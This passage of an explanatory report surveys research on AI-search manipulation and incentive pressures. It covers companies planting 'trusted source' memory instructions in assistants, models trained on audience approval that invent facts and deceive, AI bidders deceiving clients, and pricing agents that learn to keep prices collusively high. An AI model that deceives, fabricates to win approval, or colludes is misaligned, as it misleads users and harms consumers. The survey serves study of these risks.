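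This is a clear case of many firms converging on one manipulative tactic. According to Microsoft, every case involved a real business rather than hackers or scammers, and one of the businesses sold security products. A health service and a crypto blog don't compete for customers and have no obvious reason to coordinate, but each wanted recommendations for itself and used nearly the same trick. A single use can cause harm if someone gets biased medical or financial advice. The harm can also accumulate as more companies use the tactic. If an assistant's memory lists thirty companies as trusted sources, the list is no more useful for judging any one of them than an empty list would be.

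The companies probably didn't discover the trick independently. Microsoft traced it to freely available tools that supply ready-made code for the buttons and are advertised as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". These tools resemble Outsider Enterprise's scam templates, except that their users run legitimate businesses.

The similar wording is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. Microsoft advises security teams to find such links by searching for words like "remember" and "trusted source". If its own researchers searched the same way, they would have missed companies that phrased their requests differently. The figures also count attempts rather than successes. Microsoft noted that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviors.

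### Answers made from earlier answers

Companies also try to influence chatbots by publishing more pages. Axios reports that some companies post rankings of the best products in their field and include their own, while others pay people to praise them on Reddit. If someone asks a chatbot to compile such a ranking and another chatbot later cites it, the first chatbot's answer becomes a source for the second's.

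Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this loop in *RAG Collapse*. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. In each round, a model answered a question ten times using a set of web pages, then expanded one of its answers into an article, which the researchers added to the available pages. In one version they replaced all the pages at once, in another only one page per round, and in the most realistic version the new articles competed with the original pages in a search.

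Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in what Druck and Smith call collapse. For questions that compare products, people or places, collapse means that all ten answers named exactly the same ones. When they asked who the best streamers on Twitch were, the model at first gave varied lists. After five rounds, each streamer appeared either in every answer or in none. One who had started in half of the answers was now in all of them, and another who had often appeared was now in none. When they ran the same question nine times, the final list named different streamers each time, so a place on it was partly luck.

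Collapse often began after a single new article. The model cited articles based on its own answers 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for pages written by people. The articles based on its answers addressed the question more directly, but even among pages with top scores for directness, organization and relevance, the model cited them almost three times as often as the others. AI authorship alone didn't seem to matter much. A detector classified nearly 40% of the original pages as AI-written, yet only about 3% of the comparison questions had collapsed before the new articles appeared.

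If this bias also operates in commercial AI search, it gives companies a new incentive to ask a chatbot for the best products in their field, add their own to the answer and publish the result, hoping the familiar wording will earn a citation. Druck and Smith didn't test altered answers, so it is unknown whether this would work.

Druck and Smith both work for Graphite, a firm that advises companies on how to appear in AI search. Graphite benefits if clients believe chatbots will soon settle on a fixed list of brands. The paper is fairly open about its limits, though. The simulations added AI articles but no new human ones, and each article answered the exact question the model would be asked again. Real AI search services may filter out near-duplicates or AI text. Druck and Smith say they haven't proved that such a collapse is happening outside their simulations. OpenAI told Axios that it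 was "constantly refining" its search ranking and model behavior.

*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, by Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), examines the earlier step of finding pages. For each of 1,000 questions, the researchers took ten pages from Google and added up to 20 AI-written ones. A cheap model wrote these in the style of a content farm by combining material from the original ten. When AI pages made up 67% of the pool, they took about 80% of the top ten places, leaving about two for the original pages. A random draw would have left three or four.

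The accuracy of the answers hardly changed, starting at 68% and ending at 68% or 70%, depending on the ranking method. Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy" because the system has lost its variety of sources, but anyone who checked only the answers would not notice.

The researchers also tested pages in which a model had been used to replace facts with plausible errors. When these pages made up 67% of the pool, they took 19% of the top ten places under a ranking method based on matching words, and accuracy fell to 66%. A language model that ranked the pages kept almost all of them out, but using one for every search would be expensive. It was much worse at excluding the content-farm pages, which is understandable because 67% of them contained the right answer by the researchers' test, compared with 52% of the originals.

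The AI pages did well partly because they combined what the original pages had reported, much as Ben reworks Ana's stories in the spillover example. The ten originals stayed available throughout the experiment, so it couldn't show how accuracy would change if their publishers lost so many readers that they stopped writing new pages.

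## What happens when language models are trained to win an audience

In most of the experiments on AI search, researchers told a model how to rewrite a page without training it. A seller can also train a model on the reactions of its audience, so that it gradually learns whatever persuades them. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what else models learn from this training. Training for sales, votes or likes usually made the models more successful and somewhat more likely to mislead, though many of the changes were small and one important result went in the opposite direction.

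### Three simulated contests

The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. For each task, El and Zou used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and a different 1,024 for testing. They always instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

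The audience was 20 characters, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each had a short biography, and the paper prints two of these, for Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two competing messages, commented on them and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like.

El and Zou trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways:

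1. Keep the winning message. The model writes two messages about the same item, and the audience votes. Training then makes the model more likely to write messages like the winner, and the loser is thrown away.
2. Learn from the comments too. The model also learns to predict what all 20 characters wrote about the two messages, which may teach it why one of them won.

The first method is much like Alchian's selection, except that it happens inside one company's model instead of across a market. It also takes little computing power, since a training run took one to two hours on a single graphics processor.

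### Gains and harms

Each trained model competed against its untrained version on the test items, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. GPT-4o checked the messages for five kinds of harm. The table shows the results for the second training method, whose models won slightly more often on average.

| Task and harm | Model | Win rate | Harm before | Harm after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
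| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 53.0% | 26.69% | 29.87% | +11.9% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 23.02% | 24.97% | +8.5% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
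| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16.3% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 0.98% | 1.37% | +39.8% |

Qwen's social media posts changed the most. About 17 of the 1,024 contained disinformation before training and 49 afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, a news article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, but the trained model wrote that it had killed 80. In a sales example, the trained model praised the "soft and flexible silicone" of a watch case whose description didn't mention silicone.

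Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation, so a model can win more likes without inventing more.

The relative changes make some small differences look large. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation, for example, is a rise from about 23 pitches to about 27. A rough check that treats the texts from before and after training as independent samples suggests that most of the changes in the table, taken individually, could easily be due to chance. The two that stand out are both in social media disinformation, and they go in opposite directions. The overall pattern supports El and Zou's conclusion better than the individual changes do. Across both training methods, 18 of 20 comparisons showed more harm after training, although these comparisons are not fully independent because both methods started from the same two models.

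The paper's abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. The method that gained Llama 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The gains in sales and votes are percentage points above an even split with the untrained model, so a "6.3% increase in sales" means a win rate of 56.3%.

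Deception can't explain most of Llama's success in sales. Even if every misleading pitch had beaten an opponent it would otherwise have lost to, the 2.6% of pitches that misled could account for at most 2.6 of the 5.9 points gained. The rest may have come from livelier writing. When Qwen trained only on winning sales pitches, its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its win rate was 50.1%, so it gained practically nothing. El and Zou don't report training a model on randomly chosen messages, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from pleasing the audience and how much from retraining a model on its own output.

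The definitions of harm are also crude. "Disinformation" means any figure that the source text didn't contain, even a correct one, so false statements without numbers don't count. "Populism" means charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". More than a fifth of the statements contained such phrases before any training, and a candidate might sincerely want to use them. GPT-4o's labels matched those of people who checked samples of the results in most cases, but it missed 4 of 10 examples of unsafe encouragement.

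### Human customers, another audience and another model

El and Zou then asked people to compare Llama's sales pitches from before and after training on the simulated audience's comments. They preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% win rate with the simulated audience. This is good evidence that training a model on simulated customers' feedback can make its sales pitches more persuasive to real people.

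The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's calculation suggests, because the calculation treats the 925 choices as independent even though they came from 38 people and covered only 49 products. Participants also only said which description would make them more likely to buy. The test didn't measure whether they preferred the misleading pitches in particular, and at Llama's rate only one or two of the 49 products would have had a misleading pitch.

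Changing the audience affected the harms more than the gains. El and Zou repeated the training with an audience of characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by an average of 19.3% and 18.0% across both models and both methods. But the average change in election disinformation was almost zero, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. Social media disinformation rose by 9.2% on average only because one version of Qwen produced 77.4% more of it, while the other three trained models produced less. Harmful behavior increased in 13 of the 20 comparisons, down from 18 with the first audience.

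El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers adapt the company's models. The service rejected the election job as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media jobs, and El and Zou found no comparable restriction on training for those purposes. Training on the winning sales pitches gave GPT-4o-mini a win rate of 58.1%. The rejection provided very little protection in this case, because El and Zou trained Qwen and Llama for the same election task on their university's computers, outside OpenAI's control.

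### One model is not a market

During training, both messages in each contest came from the same model. In testing, the trained model competed against the version from before training. No rival adapted in response, no new sellers entered, and nobody had a reputation to lose. The experiment therefore shows a pressure on each individual seller, candidate or influencer, not how a whole market of them would behave. Experiments with pricing software do let several learning programs react to each other. The experiment also gives some support to the creator game's assumption that tricks win attention, because it shows that a model can learn tricks nobody asked for.

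The simulated customers also saw only the two pitches, so they couldn't have known that the silicone detail was made up. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may recognize fabrication and punish it. Their setup is closer to the market for clickbait than to one with repeat customers.

### Later tests of the same pressure

Nobody appears to have published an exact replication. The closest follow-up, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), uses a courtroom game built from trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model plays the prosecutor and gets a fixed list of evidence. A larger model plays a juror and, after each of three speeches, gives the probability that it would convict. The fixed list makes the prosecutor's fabrications easier to detect.

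The researchers used reinforcement learning, which shifts a model toward producing text that scores well. The score was almost entirely the change in the juror's probability. With a juror who began at 10%, the smallest model raised the probability by 49 points before training and 86 points after. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, tasks they hadn't been trained on.

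A skeptical audience made this worse. The smallest model used false information in 73% of games after training with a neutral juror and in nearly all of them after training with a stubborn one. Fabrication, misrepresentation and pressure were among the strategies most strongly associated with a change of mind. Logical arguments were too, but the score did not reward honest persuasion more than deception.

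Wei and colleagues then tried to stop the models from using bad strategies. Instructions that listed the forbidden strategies helped at first, but their effect faded as training went on. Models trained to recognize fabrications learned to do so almost perfectly but still used about as many bad strategies as before. Deducting points for each bad strategy cut their number by more than half, but the models also gained much less persuasiveness. The smallest model became about 27% more persuasive with the penalty, compared with about 75% when only the juror's opinion counted. A company that adopts such a penalty on its own may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is the trap Scott Alexander's essay describes.

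*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests customer-service agents in 112 cases and reports a partly contrary result. The researchers check that a model knows, for example, that a customer is owed a refund, then give it a business reason to refuse. In their training experiments, none of the rewards that favored the business increased lying by more than noise, and training for honesty reduced it.

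Two differences may explain this. First, the customer-service test focuses on denials of something the model had just shown it knew, while Wei and colleagues also counted made-up claims that the model may have believed. Training for persuasion may increase careless invention more easily than deliberate lying. Second, the simulated customers could look up the company's policy, so lying was riskier than it was for El and Zou's models.

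The best evidence from real people concerns politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 participants discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also systematically reduced accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gains to the models' ability to find and use a lot of information quickly. Because the participants were real people, the link between persuasion and inaccuracy can't be explained entirely by the odd tastes of simulated audiences. However, these models weren't competing with each other.

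### Several agents at once

Some newer experiments do include rivals. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two AI bidders compete for a contract by describing their abilities to an AI client that can't verify their claims. A bidder then reviews the contest and rewrites its own instructions. Nobody retrains the model, so this is closer to a marketer changing tactics than to El and Zou's method.

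All six tested models won more often after revising their approach, and they deceived the client in a larger share of their turns. When the instructions didn't mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64% to 78%. But the models already deceived the client in at least 84% of contests before any revision, so competition increased the deception rather than creating it.

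Ying and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their claim that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that alternatives can't displace, because each bidder revised its instructions only once. A version of Gemini that the researchers told to revise toward honesty even reached a 100% win rate, but it still made more than five deceptive claims per contest. Bidders that revised without such guidance made fewer than four.

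*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a more realistic marketplace. AI sellers choose the quality of their products and the quality they advertise, while AI buyers learn the true quality after paying and leave ratings. The sellers exaggerated quality when ratings were the only restraint, but did so less when they could back a claim with a deposit that a deceived buyer could collect. Suppose a good product sells for $10 and costs $6 to make, while a bad one costs $2. Selling the bad one as good earns $8 instead of $4, but losing a $5 deposit would reduce that to $3.

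According to Lei and colleagues, an earlier experiment with AI sellers and human buyers produced the same two results. In their own market, however, every participant ran on GPT-4o, so if many sellers there choose the same trick, it may be because they share that model's tendencies.

*CHASE* (2026) simulated many content creators repeatedly adapting to a language model that ranked their work. Over 20 rounds, both the features of their documents and the relationship between ranking and quality changed, although the ranking model stayed the same. The paper limits this finding to its simulation.

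Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes and that their later posts drifted away from the personalities in their profiles. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that agreeable posts attracted upvotes and that agents drifted toward seeking approval.

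These votes are a poor substitute for clicks or sales, though. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, and that the votes didn't reflect quality. Because the agents got so little feedback, the drift may have come as much from what they had been reading as from any reward.

### Training on real clicks

Companies already train models on the behavior of real audiences. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a Meta model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. The researchers collected past ads that differed only in their wording and trained a scoring model to predict which version would get more clicks. They then used reinforcement learning to train AdLlama to write text that scored well, penalizing it for excessive length and for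 straying too far from the original model.

Between February and April 2024, Meta tested AdLlama with 34,849 US advertisers, comparing it with an older model trained only to imitate selected examples. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click rate of about 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for the others. This is a relative increase of 6.7%, or two more clicks per thousand views. They also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, about 20 each instead of 17.

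The published AdLlama results cover clicks, views and the number of ads, but not the ads' accuracy, so they neither confirm nor contradict El and Zou's finding about deception. AdLlama also learned from past ads in a single round, and advertisers decided which suggestions to use, so an honest advertiser could reject a false claim, though a dishonest or hurried advertiser might not.

A tool like this changes how tactics spread. The publishers in Veles had to test headlines or copy each other's, but Meta can learn from many advertisers' results and offer what works to all of them at once. If the scoring model rates a misleading phrase highly, thousands of businesses could receive it without looking for it. Meta could also remove the phrase for all of them, which nobody could do for the independent publishers in Veles.

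Other systems use somewhat different rewards. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) aims to beat the click rate of human-written text. *RELATE* (2026) combines measures of quality and variety with the rate at which ads lead to a purchase or other desired action. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) uses separate controls for making a headline engaging and for suppressing clickbait, and argues that engaging headlines needn't be clickbait. It hasn't yet tested its headlines on real readers' clicks, so it doesn't show that the restrained versions could beat clickbait.

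In *PushGen*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe how the Chinese video app Kuaishou encountered this problem in its system for writing phone notifications, which serves hundreds of millions of people a day. They explored reinforcement learning on clicks, but people were much more likely to click on a notification that mentioned a celebrity or a specific number. A model trained on those clicks could learn to add such details whether or not they matched the video. Bie and colleagues considered the resulting inaccuracies unacceptable and held the method back. They don't report how often these inaccuracies occurred, but El and Zou's disinformation test counted the same kind of error, invented numbers.

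Kuaishou instead trained its writing model on good past notifications and had a second model choose the candidate notification most likely to get clicks. Click rates on the replaced notifications still rose by 14%. Choosing among candidates pushes the writing model toward exaggeration less than training it directly on clicks would, but the second model may still choose a candidate that exaggerates.

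The company also had a commercial reason for restraint, since poor notifications lead people to turn them off or delete the app. A content farm has far less to lose and could use the same published methods to train a model on clicks.

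## Pricing software that learns to keep prices high

Pricing programs face rivals that adapt to them, unlike El and Zou's trained models. Economists have studied these programs in simulated markets and at real gas stations. The programs can end up charging more than the competitive price even though nobody designed them to, which economists call algorithmic collusion. The competitive price here is the equilibrium price when sellers compete for only one round.

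### When a price cut stops paying

Suppose two gas stations face each other across a road, and each chooses a high or a low price every morning. The table shows what the first station earns that day.

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| First station charges high | $1,000 | $200 |
| First station charges low | $1,600 | $600 |

On any single day, a station earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does. If both stations considered only that day's profit, they would both charge the low price and earn $600 each. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and drivers benefit from it.

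But the stations compete again the next day. Suppose each keeps its price high as long as the other does, and answers a cut with a few days of low prices. A station that undercuts gains $600 that day, then loses $400 for every day of the price war, so the war has to last at least two days to make the cut unprofitable. If the rival takes three days to notice, the cut gains $1,800, and the war has to last at least five days. When software checks a competitor's price every few minutes, even a short price war can therefore deter undercutting.

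Patience matters too. If a station values tomorrow's dollar at *δ* dollars today, even a price war that never ends deters a cut only when

400 × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) > 600,

which requires *δ* to be above 0.6.

The stations don't need to communicate, since each can read the other's sign. A similar calculation protected customers in Klein and Leffler's model by keeping sellers honest, because cheating would have lost them more in future profits than it gained. Here, the calculation makes customers pay more. Two stations that always charge the low price are also in equilibrium, so we can't predict from theory alone which outcome a pair of programs will reach.

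### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the experiment with two simple programs. Each used Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for every price in every situation. With 15 possible prices and a memory of only the previous round, a program had 225 situations and 3,375 scores. After each round it updated the score of the price it had just charged. With the settings that the paper examines most closely,

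new score = 0.85 × old score + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the new situation).

The last term accounts for retaliation. A price cut may bring a large immediate profit, but its score falls if it leads to a situation where even the best price scores badly. The programs first chose prices at random, then increasingly chose whichever price had the highest score.

The programs' profits ended up 85% of the way from the competitive level to what a monopolist who owned both firms would earn. The figure stayed between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation.

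High prices alone might only mean that the programs had learned badly. In an earlier study, programs with no memory had kept prices up though they couldn't retaliate against anyone. To test for retaliation, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program lowered its price by about 13% in the next round. Prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds, and in more than 95% of cases the program that cut its price lost more than it gained.

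Programs set to weight the next round's profit at 35% of the current round's reached only 16% on the profit scale. This roughly matches theory, which predicts that the threat of a permanent price war can sustain the monopoly price in this market only if that weight is above about 40%.

With mid-range settings, the programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take eight years at five minutes a round, although their profits began to rise much earlier. The collusion was specific to each pair. When the researchers matched trained programs with new opponents, the profit figure dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time. The figure was 64% with three firms, 56% with four, and below 60% when one firm kept entering and leaving at random.

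### Language models as price-setters

A language model comes already trained, so a firm can use one without first giving it eight years of practice. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put two GPT-4 agents in almost the same market for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits from up to the last 100 rounds, and notes it had written in the previous round. Its instructions made long-run profit the top priority. They didn't mention retaliation or reveal that the competitor was a computer, and the agents could affect each other only through their prices.

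The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. In one, they told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". In the other, they encouraged riskier experiments and pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. A shopkeeper could write either version without intending to fix prices. Agents with the undercutting hint ended at an average price of 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. Agents with the profitability reminder charged substantially more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and their combined profits came close to the monopoly level.

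When the two versions competed, the agent with the undercutting hint charged less and earned more. A seller who copied this rival would adopt the same hint, which leads to lower prices. Imitation of the kind Alchian described could therefore undo some of the collusion.

The agents' notes give some indication of why prices stayed high. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then returned to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's plans with a warning about price wars. Its prices rose by an average of 0.039, or about 5% of the monopoly markup. Substituting plans to undercut the competitor lowered prices by about the same amount. Each replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain both effects, because they went in opposite directions.

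Actual retaliation was weak. After a competitor cut its price by 10 cents, an agent with the profitability reminder lowered its own by an average of one cent in the next round. Under the paper's demand formula, a firm that cut its price from 1.80 to 1.70 for one round would gain about 2.8 in profit and lose only about 1.1 to that response. The agents may have expected harsher punishment than they would have received, or something else in their training may have kept prices up. Telling the agents to prefer early profits to later ones left the average price at 1.69, although theory predicts that less patient sellers will cut prices more.

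In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, and included the profitability reminder. The average price was 1.79, or 22% above the competitive level. A separate study by the same group also found the tendency to varying degrees in Claude and Gemini models.

### How easily the collusion breaks down

Critics of the laboratory results have argued that collusion depends on long training, similar programs and a stable market with few firms. The objection about training mostly doesn't apply to language models, but newer experiments support some of the others. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) varied the number of patient language-model agents.

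| Agents | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

The figure for three agents is surprising because collusion should get harder with each extra firm, though three agents did take longer to coordinate than two. Agents that differed in patience colluded less. When a language model competed with a Q-learning program, prices stayed near the competitive level for all 1,000 rounds because the Q-learning program couldn't interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate.

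Having more firms in a market doesn't always prevent collusion. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce instead of what to charge, and average prices were 12% to 32% above the competitive level. Experiments with six firms gave similar results. The leading firms made most of the production cuts, but every firm profited. Agents can also avoid competition by specializing. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that could sell several products divided the market between them.

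Fish and colleagues still found high prices when they added random changes in demand. Real firms also face changes in their own costs that competitors can't see, so a rival's price cut may be an attempt to take customers or the result of lower costs. A program that punishes both will start pointless price wars. Calvano and colleagues list this problem among the questions they left open.

### German gas stations

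*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies a real market, German gas stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was spreading.

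Stations that buy pricing software may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, a station with rising profits might have more money to spend on it. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a particular station would, because they expected headquarters to help with the cost. This method works only if brands that promote the software don't also change their stations' margins in some other way, which is hard to verify.

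Clark and Ershov (2023) give figures from the accepted version of the study, which they co-wrote. Adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average, but stations without a local competitor saw no increase. Those stations should have gained too if the software had simply been better at judging demand. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. Where all had adopted, margins were almost 40% higher than where none had. For a station that makes 10 cents a liter, that would add about €2 to the price of filling a 50-liter tank.

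In the markets where all stations had adopted the software, they also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This fits the two-station example, in which a fast response makes undercutting unprofitable. German law requires stations to disclose their prices, which helps the software respond quickly.

This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, but it doesn't establish that separate programs learned to collude. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted the same product from an outside developer, a2i Systems. Clark and Ershov couldn't see which software each station used, and they recommend that competition authorities find out.

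### When competitors share a vendor

If competitors use the same vendor, it can collect data from all of them and use it to advise each one. Economists call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement. The programs don't have to learn to collude by trial and error, because the vendor already has several competitors' data and influences their prices. Two firms can also use the same language model without sharing any data, as in Fish and colleagues' experiment, where each agent received only its own firm's sales and the public prices.

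The best-known disputed case involves RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to American landlords. Renters accused the company's clients of using the software to fix rents. According to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the settling defendants agreed to pay $359,925,000 and change their business practices. They deny wrongdoing, and the court never decided who was right. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the court has approved the agreement. In a separate case, the landlord LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. The settlements don't establish whether the software raised rents or by how much.

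Competition law can deal with competitors that share a pricing vendor more easily than with pricing software that learns independently, because it mainly targets agreements and communication between competitors. Clark and Ershov write that in most countries, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition law, even if customers end up paying collusive prices. They discuss proposals to ban particular pricing rules and to test software in simulated markets before firms use it. Germany's Monopolies Commission has suggested that, if the evidence gets stronger, firms accused of illegal conduct might have to prove that their algorithms didn't contribute. It also raised the possibility of holding outside software experts liable.

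An investigator can force a price cut and watch how a pricing program responds, as Calvano and colleagues did, which gives testing a program an advantage over questioning an executive. Asking the program is less useful than testing it. Fish and colleagues received an assurance from ChatGPT that it wouldn't help sellers collude, although agents based on GPT-4 had kept prices high in their experiment. In May 2026, a US Justice Department official warned companies that "The model did it" does not count as compliance.

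### From prices to content

Some of these findings also apply to publishers and marketers. Optimizers can reach a harmful outcome without being told to, and a few words in a prompt can change how harmful that outcome is. A shared supplier can also spread one practice to many firms, as happened with the "Summarize with AI" buttons.

Pricing programs, however, hurt customers when they escape a Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas publishers hurt readers when they stay in one. In the contest with hidden instructions for chatbots, all four sellers lost recommendations because none had a reason to hold back. If the sellers had learned to punish manipulation as Calvano's programs punished price cuts, they would have been better off, and shoppers would probably have received more honest advice.

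Price collusion also requires a few sellers who can watch each other and expect to keep competing. A content farm has thousands of competitors and can't practically punish one of them for a misleading headline. Remedies for collusion may therefore not help readers, and may even make things worse. More competition tends to lower gas prices, but among content farms it adds to the clutter. Mixing different kinds of pricing program disrupted collusion in the laboratory, but a similar mix may not reduce clickbait, which attracts clicks whatever software competitors use. One operator with a hundred sites can also fill a news feed without anyone's cooperation, whereas margins in German gas markets didn't rise when only one of the competing stations used pricing software.

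Economists can also express the harm from pricing software as a percentage because they have a baseline. They can calculate the competitive price in a simulation, or compare gas stations with and without the software. Nobody has an equally clear baseline for a news feed without content farms.

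## How much AI-made content there is and what harm has been measured

Without a baseline for a healthy news feed, researchers usually count AI-made material, which is easier than finding out what it does to people. The published figures describe four different quantities:

1. Content produced is everything that operators publish, whether or not anyone sees it.
2. Content shown is what appears in people's feeds, search results and chatbot answers.
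3. Content consumed is what people open, read, watch or buy.
4. Harm caused is how much worse off people are than they would have been without the content.

The number of AI-made articles published can be far larger than the number that find an audience. The publisher in the earlier example generated 50,000 articles, and about 50 found one. The amount of content is also a poor measure of harm. A plumber who uses a chatbot to describe the firm's services adds a page to the web without deceiving anyone, while a single fake doctor can direct thousands of people to a recalled supplement.

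### Pages, sites and articles

An AI detector flagged about 10% of a random sample of English web pages from July 2026 as written or substantially edited by AI, according to *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study published in August 2026. Pew took 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 snapshots made since January 2021 by Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that regularly copies a large part of the public web, and ran the text through a free detector called Open Pangram.

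Many of those pages were published before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The detector flagged 35% of the pages published since then. That figure is based only on the 10% to 15% of pages that carry a publication date, which may not be typical of the rest.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 35% of new websites contained AI-written or AI-assisted text by mid-2025. The team, from Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford, sampled websites that the Internet Archive had first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. The result matches Pew's 35% partly by coincidence, because Pew's figure covers everything dated after November 2022, not only the newest sites of mid-2025.

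A larger study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), found a much higher share than Pew did. It examined 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in many languages and corrected for detector errors. It estimates that 24% of all pages, and 33% of pages entirely in English, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then.

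*DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) classified whole sites instead of pages, counting a site only if most or all of its informational text came from a language model. Such sites made up 2.0% of the English-language sites that first appeared in its data in late 2022 and 20.9% of those that first appeared in the first seven months of 2026. Graphite, the marketing firm where Druck and Smith work, looked only at new articles. Its study *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* estimates that close to 50% were written mainly by AI in each of five consecutive quarters.

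| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT's launch | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages only in English, August 2026 | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
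| He and colleagues | New sites with mostly AI text, early 2026 | 21% |
| *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* | New articles, early 2026 | 50% |

Simple arithmetic explains some of these differences. Suppose the web has 1,000 pages, none written by AI, and gains 100 a year, half of them written by AI. After one year, 50 of 1,100 pages are AI-written, or 4.5%. After two years the share is 8.3%. AI's share of all pages can therefore rise while its share of new articles stays steady. This doesn't explain why the overall share has been rising faster, though, since in this example it grows less in the second year than in the first. AI text may be spreading on pages that aren't articles, such as descriptions of a company's services, or people may be using AI to rewrite old pages.

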